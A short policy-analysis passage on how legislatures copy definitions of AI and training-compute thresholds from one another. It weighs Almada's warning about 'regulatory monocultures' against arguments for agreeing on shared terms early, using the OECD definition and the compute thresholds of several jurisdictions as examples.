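Adams and colleagues assume that AI has no single correct definition and that each definition is a choice suited to a purpose. A legislature that copies a definition therefore also copies someone else's choice. Faveri, Shank and colleagues (2025) write in *Aiming for AI Interoperability* that rule-makers face a dilemma, because new rules can improve on the old ones but add to the confusion, while copied rules are simpler but entrench the existing ones.

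Almada warns of "regulatory monocultures", in which many countries rely on the same concepts and a change in technology undermines them all at once. Training compute is a plausible example. If developers find ways to build very dangerous models with much less compute, those models will fall below the thresholds in California, New York, Illinois and South Korea. The EU is better protected because the Commission can designate a model below its threshold.

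The usual reply is that agreed terms can change. The OECD revised its definition four and a half years after adopting it, and the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already provided for regular reviews. CSIS says the frontier frameworks generally allow updates to their thresholds. Almada also argues that shared concepts let regulators understand one another and learn from each other's mistakes, even when their rules differ.

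These are good reasons to agree on words early, but laws that copied the original wording don't change when it is revised. American federal law still has the definition that the OECD replaced in 2023, and only the legislature can change California's compute threshold. A law could stay current by referring to the OECD's definition as amended over time, but its scope could then change without a vote in the legislature, and most countries would have no vote at the OECD either.
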